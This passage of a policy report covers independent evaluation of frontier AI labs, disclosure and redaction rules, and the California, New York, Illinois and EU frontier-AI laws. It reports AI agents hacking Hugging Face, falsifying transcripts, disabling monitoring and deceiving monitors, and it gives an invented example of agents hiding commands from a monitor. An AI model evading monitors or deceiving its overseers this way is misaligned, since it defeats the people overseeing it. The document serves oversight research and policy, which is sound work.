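As of late November, no published findings had clearly come from the new agreements. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared after the October announcement, but METR had started both before it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic had just announced. They called their review relatively lightweight.

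The November review of automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more internal data. The evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible, contrary to Anthropic's view, that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is a good example of what deep access can produce. It does not show how well the embedded arrangement works, because the review began two months before the announcement and its terms gave Anthropic a broader right to redact than the October terms do.

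The first results from OpenAI's assessors will take longer. Transluce will be on site for six weeks, until about mid-January. If Apollo Research began its four-month pilot when it announced it, the pilot will end in mid-March.

Even then, two evaluators with identical contracts could get very different access. One might ask for 40 sets of records and receive 38 within a day, while the other asks for the same number and waits three weeks for half of them. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If METR did the same at Anthropic, readers could start to compare how the two companies behave, though a company's willingness to cooperate may change after the first report it dislikes.

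## Publishing findings while protecting confidential information

An evaluator with good access will learn things that a company has sound reasons to keep private. Publishing all of them may help a competitor or an attacker. But if the company decides what the evaluator can publish, readers cannot tell whether it removed a secret or a bad result. It helps to separate the facts readers need, such as how often a monitor fails, from the details behind them, such as how to get past the monitor, because most reasons for secrecy cover only the details.

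### Six reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Does it justify withholding the fact? | What detail does it justify withholding? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Sometimes, for a while, if the fact is itself the secret | Training methods, model design, exact computing figures |
| Security | At most until the company has fixed the weakness | Steps that would let someone exploit it |
| Misuse | Rarely | Dangerous instructions and the prompts that extract them |
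| Personal data | No | Names, conversations, anything that identifies a person |
| Legal privilege | No | What the company and its lawyers told each other |
| Embarrassment | No | None |

Trade secrets cause the most trouble. A person familiar with the negotiations between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. For example, a new design that lets a model reason without writing anything down is both a trade secret and relevant to risk. Readers need to know that monitors can see less of the model's reasoning, but they don't need the details of the design. When the fact readers need is itself the secret, delaying publication may be enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models are related to its public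 ones, and publish it a little later.

Security now includes keeping some information from the models themselves because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a misaligned model could use published details of a company's safeguards to evade them. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic has admitted that its monitoring depends partly on obscurity.

Details that could enable misuse are easier to protect, and so are legally privileged documents. An evaluator can report that a model helped with a dangerous step in a biology task without naming the step. If an AI agent breaks into a server and the company's lawyers write a memo about it, the company can announce the break-in and still keep the memo private.

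According to Charnock and colleagues, Dario Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. A company could still hide an embarrassing finding by calling it commercially sensitive, since any bad finding could cost it sales. A better test is whether the information would help a competitor improve its own products. Under that test, a company could not withhold the finding that its monitor misses a fifth of attacks, because a competitor's engineers would learn nothing they could use.

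### METR's four criteria for redactions

For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged the cuts by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
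- **Materiality:** whether any cut mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but it noted that one of the four covered commercially sensitive material that was not intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

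This check is useful because METR had read the material it was judging, but its materiality test covers only passages that bear on METR's disagreements with Anthropic. A reader who wants to know whether METR was right to *agree* with Anthropic might need other passages. This limit mattered little in March, but it would matter much more for METR's November review of automated research, where Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

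The criteria also cover only passages that the company wrote and then removed, so a company can avoid a visible redaction by never putting an awkward passage in its report. Anthropic gave METR other information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it. The same problem arose in the May review of Anthropic's survey of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had no specific redactions to judge. Some of the evidence was still non-public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out.

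Evaluators can partly make up for this by saying which of their conclusions rest on non-public evidence, as METR tries to do. In its report on four companies, METR also stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Such a statement is easy to make and applies even to redactions that readers cannot see, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

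### What evaluators may publish

A few days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

The terms Anthropic then announced gave the company no veto over METR's findings and let METR object publicly to excessive redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions are limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have similar rights.

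SecureBio, in the lowest tier, still needs permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The risk of misuse is an especially good reason for secrecy there, but Anthropic could address it with a narrow right to redact dangerous passages and doesn't need control over SecureBio's conclusions.

OpenAI's terms have varied more. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report after their summer pilot, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

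Apollo Research announced better terms in November. It will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it could not assess. In the announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has a more serious restriction. According to thezvi, it will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models the public has the fewest other ways to learn about.

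Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo finds independent proof. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for proof, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule should stop evaluators from publishing a mistaken remark as fact. But OpenAI could decline to confirm a true one, and readers might then learn only that it had refused to confirm something. Asking for confirmation could also expose the engineer, because if only three people knew about the monitor, the company could easily guess who had talked. Apollo would do better to look for the gap in the logs before asking.

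### One finding under four sets of terms

In an invented example, an evaluator stages 300 harmful acts, and the company's monitor misses 60 of them, or 20%. The company has claimed to catch more than 90%. In 50 of the tests, the agent hides its commands in a type of file that the monitor doesn't open properly, and the monitor misses 45 of those. It misses only 15 of the other 250. An agent therefore escapes detection 90% of the time if it uses this trick and 6% of the time otherwise. The company needs six weeks to fix the problem.

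| Terms | What the public learns | What the public still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a veto and uses it | Nothing, or only that a review took place | Whether the monitor works |
| Summary only | Evaluators found a weakness, and the company is fixing it | How often the monitor fails, and that the company's claim was wrong |
| Narrow redaction right | The monitor missed 60 of 300 acts, and one trick accounted for 45 of the misses | What the trick is, and whether the fix works |
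| Tiered disclosure | The same figures now, and the trick once the company has fixed the problem | The trick, for six weeks; the regulator knows it from the start |

The harm done by a company's veto depends on whether readers know about the review. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings but still allow the evaluator to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. Suppose half of all monitors are poor, and companies allow publication of 90% of good results but only 30% of bad ones. A reader who knows that a review took place but went unpublished can infer that the monitor has about an 88% chance of being poor.

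An accurate summary can still leave out the most important number. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may press evaluators to omit a near miss because it did no harm. In this example, no real agent has used the trick, so the company could argue that a short summary should not mention it.

The narrow redaction right gives the public nearly everything it needs. Readers especially need to know that most of the misses had one cause. If they knew only that the monitor missed a fifth of the acts, they might assume that every attack had an 80% chance of being caught. The company might object that revealing that such a good trick exists will encourage people to look for it. That is a fair reason to withhold the breakdown for six weeks, but it doesn't justify withholding the overall figure.

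### Telling regulators more than the public

Tiered disclosure gives each audience the detail it can use and keep safe. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that frontier developers tell only governments how they develop and deploy models, including details of architecture, computing and upcoming training runs. Developers would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. This would include near misses, which public databases of AI incidents tend to leave out.

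In the example, other companies could then check whether the same trick fooled their own monitors. Telling only the regulator would not allow this unless the regulator passed the information on. Kolt and colleagues would share such information only with developers that contribute their own, to encourage developers to take part. They admit that their categories overlap. A method for making a model safer may also add to its commercial value, so a company could argue that only the government should see the method.

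Tiered disclosure, in which regulators receive details withheld from the public, works only if regulators can use those details. Kolt and colleagues say government bodies need good information security, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. A regulator without technical staff might file a report of a flaw and never ask whether the company had fixed it.

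A regulator that has read the full version of a report can at least check whether a redaction protects confidential information or only saves the company from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send the government a largely unredacted report on very serious or unresolved concerns. However, a company could move everything awkward into the confidential version. The public version should therefore list the topics covered only in the confidential one, so that outsiders know what to ask about.

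### What companies should disclose about internal deployments

Companies also publish their own reports, and these are especially important for models that outsiders cannot use. In their 2026 paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on relevant benchmarks, and what share of the company's computing for running models they use.
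- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** which safeguards exist and how the company has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how staff respond to concerning behaviour.

The paper suggests ways to reduce the risks of these disclosures. Exact computing figures could reveal a company's strategy or encourage its rivals to race, so the company could publish a normalised figure instead. It could describe in general terms how it uses AI in training and give the specific workflow to trusted outsiders. Only regulators or evaluators would receive safeguard details that might help an attacker.

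The paper proposes that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. It favors a separate report over a chapter in the document that accompanies a new product, because a company may use a model for research unrelated to that product. A report could be short if little had changed.

They recognise that companies may not want to disclose all this at once, and suggest starting with four items: which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, which safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews. These are sensible choices, but only the last is a number, and a company could disclose all four without revealing how well its monitor works. Reporting how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer,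 as GovAI suggests, would provide much of this missing information without revealing how to evade the monitor.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false statement against them. This seems optimistic, since a written record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth.

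### Measuring hidden reasoning without revealing the design

Model architecture is a good test case for whether outsiders can verify something they are not allowed to see. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concerns designs that would let models reason, or communicate with each other, in ways people cannot read. Following work by Google DeepMind, it recommends that companies publish their models' opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing any readable steps.

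For example, suppose a conventional model passes information through 100 layers each time it writes a word. A new design might pass its internal state through those layers 50 times before writing anything, which would allow up to 5,000 layers of hidden computation. The company could report that the new model's depth was about 50 times that of a particular open-weight model. Readers would learn that the new model could do far more reasoning without showing it, but very little about how to build it.

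Redwood Research wants the figures to cover all general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would publish their method, with redactions where necessary, and also apply it to open-weight models so that other researchers could check some of the results.

An outside evaluator would verify the company's figures, possibly without seeing the architecture. Redwood thinks it might be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to report a false figure directly to the evaluator. This is weaker than inspecting the design, but it should work better here than for many other claims, because many engineers have to know a model's architecture to work on it. If half of them knew that a figure was false and would say so, interviewing five at random would expose it about 97% of the time. A false figure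 for a little-known prototype would be harder to catch.

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows, not how much the model does or whether that reasoning is harmful. It also only partly captures hidden communication between models. Redwood therefore wants companies to test how well their models can hide their reasoning, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. It also wants companies to publish a policy on how they weigh better performance against the loss of readable reasoning. Redwood accepts that some of this would reveal intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it.

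### Checking a claim without copying the data

Sharing confidential information with evaluators gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. In an earlier post, METR (2026) explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts information at the strictest level even within the organisation. After testing Anthropic's monitoring in March, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff.

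A company can reduce the risk further by keeping the data on its premises. Charnock and colleagues describe several arrangements from other fields. Companies planning a merger put competitively sensitive information in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space with a record of who has access and no way to remove material. In patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices, and every inspection is logged. Research centres that hold health records screen researchers' results before releasing them. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI worked under similar controls, with an escort and on company devices that never left the building.

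In a clean room, an evaluator could read 500 real transcripts and leave with only a count of the flags that staff had wrongly dismissed. But the company chooses what goes into the room, and the staff who screen the results could block findings. The contract should allow the screeners to remove only agreed kinds of secret and require a written reason for each removal. An independent party could keep the evaluator's notes in case of a dispute.

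Secure computing can keep the evaluator's material private as well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The test took place in an enclave, part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even its owner should not be able to see inside. It had three main steps:

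1. AVERI and Google approved the code. They relied on hardware attestation, in which the processor provides signed evidence of which program it is running.
2. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights entered the enclave, which was on Google's systems.
3. AVERI, which alone could decrypt the answers, graded them.

Google never saw these questions, so it could not prepare its model for them, and AVERI could not copy the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about content harmful in Singapore.

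The same method could in principle check a company's monitoring. The company would load a month of transcripts and review records into an enclave, and an agreed program would count how many transcripts the monitor had read and how many flags had reached a person, releasing only the totals. This would prove that the program had counted correctly, but not that the company had loaded every transcript. To check that, the evaluator would need to compare the totals with another record, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board. Someone would also still have to ask people at the company to find out why a manager ignored a warning.

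### Objections to publishing

#### People will be less candid

Charnock and colleagues worry that a company required to publish its findings may avoid looking too closely at its own practices. Staff may also censor themselves or move difficult conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. Keeping a review confidential can make people more open, which is a good reason to protect interview notes and early drafts.

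Protecting confidential information is not a good reason to withhold monitoring results. Companies could agree on a fixed list of measurements to include in every report, so that a company that had never measured its monitor's catch rate, for example, would have to say so. If they agreed on the list before anyone knew the results, companies would find it harder to omit bad ones.

#### Findings will lead to lawsuits

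California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, said they showed a "loss of control". Other companies may conclude that any incident they document could end up in a similar complaint.

But a company may still have to disclose a private report in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives companies as much reason not to investigate as not to publish, and a company that does not investigate will leave its problems unfixed. Evaluators can agree to tell the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that some risk will remain, and think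 developers mostly have to bear it because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems.

#### Attackers will learn from the reports

The usual way to protect confidential information is to publish the failure rate first and the method later. METR did something similar when it announced in March that it had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, then published more detailed findings in May. Attackers learned that weaknesses existed, but they could probably have guessed that.

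If an evaluator waits for a fix before publishing, the company could delay publication indefinitely by never finishing it. The two should therefore agree on a deadline in advance. At the deadline, the evaluator should either test the fix or tell readers that she has not. If the weakness is still dangerous, she could keep the method secret for longer but report that the company missed the deadline.

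#### Volunteers will look worse than companies that refuse

While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in may have to explain embarrassing flaws, which a competitor can avoid doing by refusing to be assessed. Charnock and colleagues think this could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to offer less access. Volunteers may gain some credit for openness, especially if they publish what they have fixed. An exit clause would make volunteering less risky, but it would do so by letting the company hide the worst findings.

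Readers can compare companies more fairly if they first check what each one has allowed outsiders to examine. A company with ten published flaws and a thorough review may well be safer than one with no published flaws and no review. Customers and investors will not always make that distinction, however, and competitors have no reason to explain it to them. Under Kolt and colleagues' rule, companies that volunteer would receive information about other developers' failures that companies outside the scheme lack. Only a requirement that covers every frontier developer would fully remove the disadvantage of publishing flaws.

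## What the law requires of companies and auditors

Most of the outside scrutiny described so far happens only because a company agrees to it, but laws can make some of it compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. All four laws require companies to disclose how they manage serious risks. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, and none sets a minimum standard for how well a company's monitors must work.

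### Four laws compared

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in 2026 through *S. 8828*, and Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three texts are very similar. They apply to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

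The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its duties in more general terms. A Code of Practice published in 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Model duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
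| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties where a model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What to monitor | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Same | Same | Systemic risks and serious incidents; the Code adds monitoring after release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
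| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the framework must describe the company's approach | Same | Annual audit | The Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| What is public | Framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to deal with systemic risk |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
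| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines are much larger than the states'. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of about $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The three state acts require all frontier developers to report incidents, but they set fines only for large developers that fail to do so.

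### Companies write their own monitoring rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. Two of these are how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

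Because a company must follow its framework, its legal duties depend on how the framework is worded. If the company commits to having staff review severe flags within a day, leaving them for a month breaks the law, but the same delay may be legal if it commits only to reviewing concerning behaviour "as appropriate". A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a vague framework. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not include. None of the three states requires a company to publish its monitor's coverage, catch rate or false-positive rate.

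### Which incidents companies must report

All three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

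Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in reported damage, so it could qualify only as the last kind of incident. The agents falsified some of their transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that these small forgeries did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The state laws might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the year's best-known AI incident. The EU's Code seems to fit better because it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

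When an incident qualifies, California requires the developer to report it within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to form a reasonable belief that the incident has happened. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, the report would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois and on 4 August in California. The "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it is certain. But the test doesn't settle whose knowledge counts, which would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw warnings that its leaders did not know about or did not understand.

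All three states set a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Internal deployment and confidential reports

In the state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A company that uses a model only in-house therefore doesn't have to publish the transparency report that must accompany a new release. Several other duties do apply to internal models:

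- The framework must cover internal use, including how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model extensively in-house.
- Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents wherever they happen.
- Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

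Companies' duties under EU law depend on their placing a model on the European market, so these duties mostly do not cover a model that never leaves the company.

The quarterly summaries could be the most useful of these duties for monitoring, but their usefulness depends on the assessments they summarize, and no state specifies how thorough an assessment must be. A developer in California can also set a different reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree to the change.

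The public will not see the summaries, because all three states exempt them and incident reports from public-records laws. The California Legislature said that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Since there are few large frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

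This secrecy makes it hard to know whether companies obey the law. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it sent its quarterly summaries or reported an incident on time. Officials may not know either, because none of the three acts gives the agency that receives the reports the power to inspect the company's systems. If a company leaves something out, the agency will probably learn of it only from an employee.

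### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees ("covered employees") for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also forbids developers from using a contract to prevent such reports. The same protections apply when a covered employee reports to a manager or to a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Illinois has nearly the same rule, but also protects reports to its emergency management agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

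Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who reviews a monitor's flags would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who notices that the monitor is switched off might not. She would then have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which both acts leave in place. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois also amended its general law to protect people who report violations of the new act in good faith.

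Neither state's list includes outside evaluators. SB 53 would not protect an employee for telling an embedded evaluator about a disabled monitor, although it could protect her for telling the attorney general the same thing. This gap is serious, given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information shared in an outside safety collaboration. Legislators could close it by adding evaluators who have a contract with the company.

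A more specific framework would also protect more disclosures. If the company promises in its framework to review severe flags within a day, an employee who reports a month's delay is reporting a violation of the law. Without that promise, she would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe the delay created a catastrophic danger.

Large developers in both states must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out anyone a report accuses. This could help with failures like OpenAI's before July, when warnings did not reach the right leaders, but a quarterly report would be far too slow to stop an attack.

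In California, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even if she had not made the report.

The Illinois act seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might correct the mistake, or another exemption might apply, but the legislature should fix it, because employees deciding whether to report their employer need to know that their reports will stay confidential.

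### Illinois's annual audit

The audit is the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two. Under the Illinois act, it has five steps:

1. The developer hires an auditor each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.
2. The company gives the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the act. It can make her work on its premises and forbid her to copy or remove anything.
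3. The auditor signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied. She describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, and sets out her methods, staff and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
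5. The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

#### Independence

Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on her findings. But the developer still chooses and pays her, as the polluting plants did with their auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat's old rules also limited repeat business and allowed auditors to be decertified. Illinois has neither rule, and it does not restrict where an auditor can work afterwards.

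The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would count, but it is less clear whether the term covers a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt the developer's products, as Accenture does with Anthropic's.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. This would ease the shortage of auditors, provided the specialists had enough influence over the conclusions.

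#### Scope

The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which deals with the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are outside that section. An auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because the company must describe this in its framework and follow it. But she has no clear duty to check whether the state received every report on time.

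The auditor also judges the company against its own framework, so a poor monitor could pass if the framework set no catch rate for it to meet. The act lets the auditor recommend improvements only to how the company ensures compliance. A good auditor could still use the assessment of internal controls to point out that a promise was too vague to test.

#### Redactions

The auditor can compare what the company published with the original documents, which makes her a better check on redactions than anything in the other two state laws. But the company can redact the auditor's report before publishing it. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The act entitles state officials who ask for the report only to a version with the permitted redactions. They might obtain the full report in an investigation, but they would first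 need a reason to open one.

Letting the auditor state publicly whether any redaction was material would be a simple improvement. The act doesn't require this, but a company could agree to it in the contract.

#### Time to prepare

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build auditing expertise. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

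### California's rules for auditors

California does not require frontier developers to have an audit, but it has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law.

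A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the final amendments to SB 813, describes a new commission that would publish two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standard would test whether a system met California's legal requirements, while the advanced standard would recognise systems that went substantially further. The commission would also set criteria for choosing verification organisations from among registered auditors, and procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register.

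The power to remove an auditor is valuable because it gives her something to lose if she approves a bad system to please a client. The two-level standard is also a good idea because it would give companies a reason to do more than the law demands, which the Illinois audit does not. But a company free to choose its verification organisation might look for the most lenient one, so the commission would need to check some of the assessments itself, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

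AB 1405's conflict rules include a 12-month waiting period to keep auditors separate from the companies they audit. The Illinois act has no such period, but a developer could make up for some of what the act lacks by choosing a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit. A September executive order is meant to speed up both California laws, so California may have standards in place before Illinois's first audits begin.

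### Federal promises and proposals

The main federal commitment so far is voluntary. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors. The accord sets no fine for a company that backs out. A company that misled the public about what it had done might still be liable under state laws against misleading business practices, which also apply to voluntary promises.

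Congress could replace this arrangement with binding rules, as the proposed FRONTIER Act attempts to do. A federal law's effect on state laws would depend partly on provisions the states have already written. California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can let a federal standard replace more of its act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could therefore leave less oversight than there is now.

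### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first big court test relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it threatens a considerable number of people and its potential harm outweighs its social value.

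Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK stresses that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents may have been minor, and the count depends partly on how hard OpenAI looked for them.

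Monitoring is central to the case. In the complaint, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's fourth kind of critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack does, but whether it qualifies would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger this revealed.

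OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies have had similar incidents, but whether OpenAI misled people about its own safety will depend on what it said and what it knew at the time.

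The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000 each, a trivial amount for a company of this size. The court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The more important request is for a court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If Bonta won, a judge could set a specific monitoring standard for OpenAI, which the state's legislature has not done for any company. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

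### Are the state laws too weak or too burdensome?

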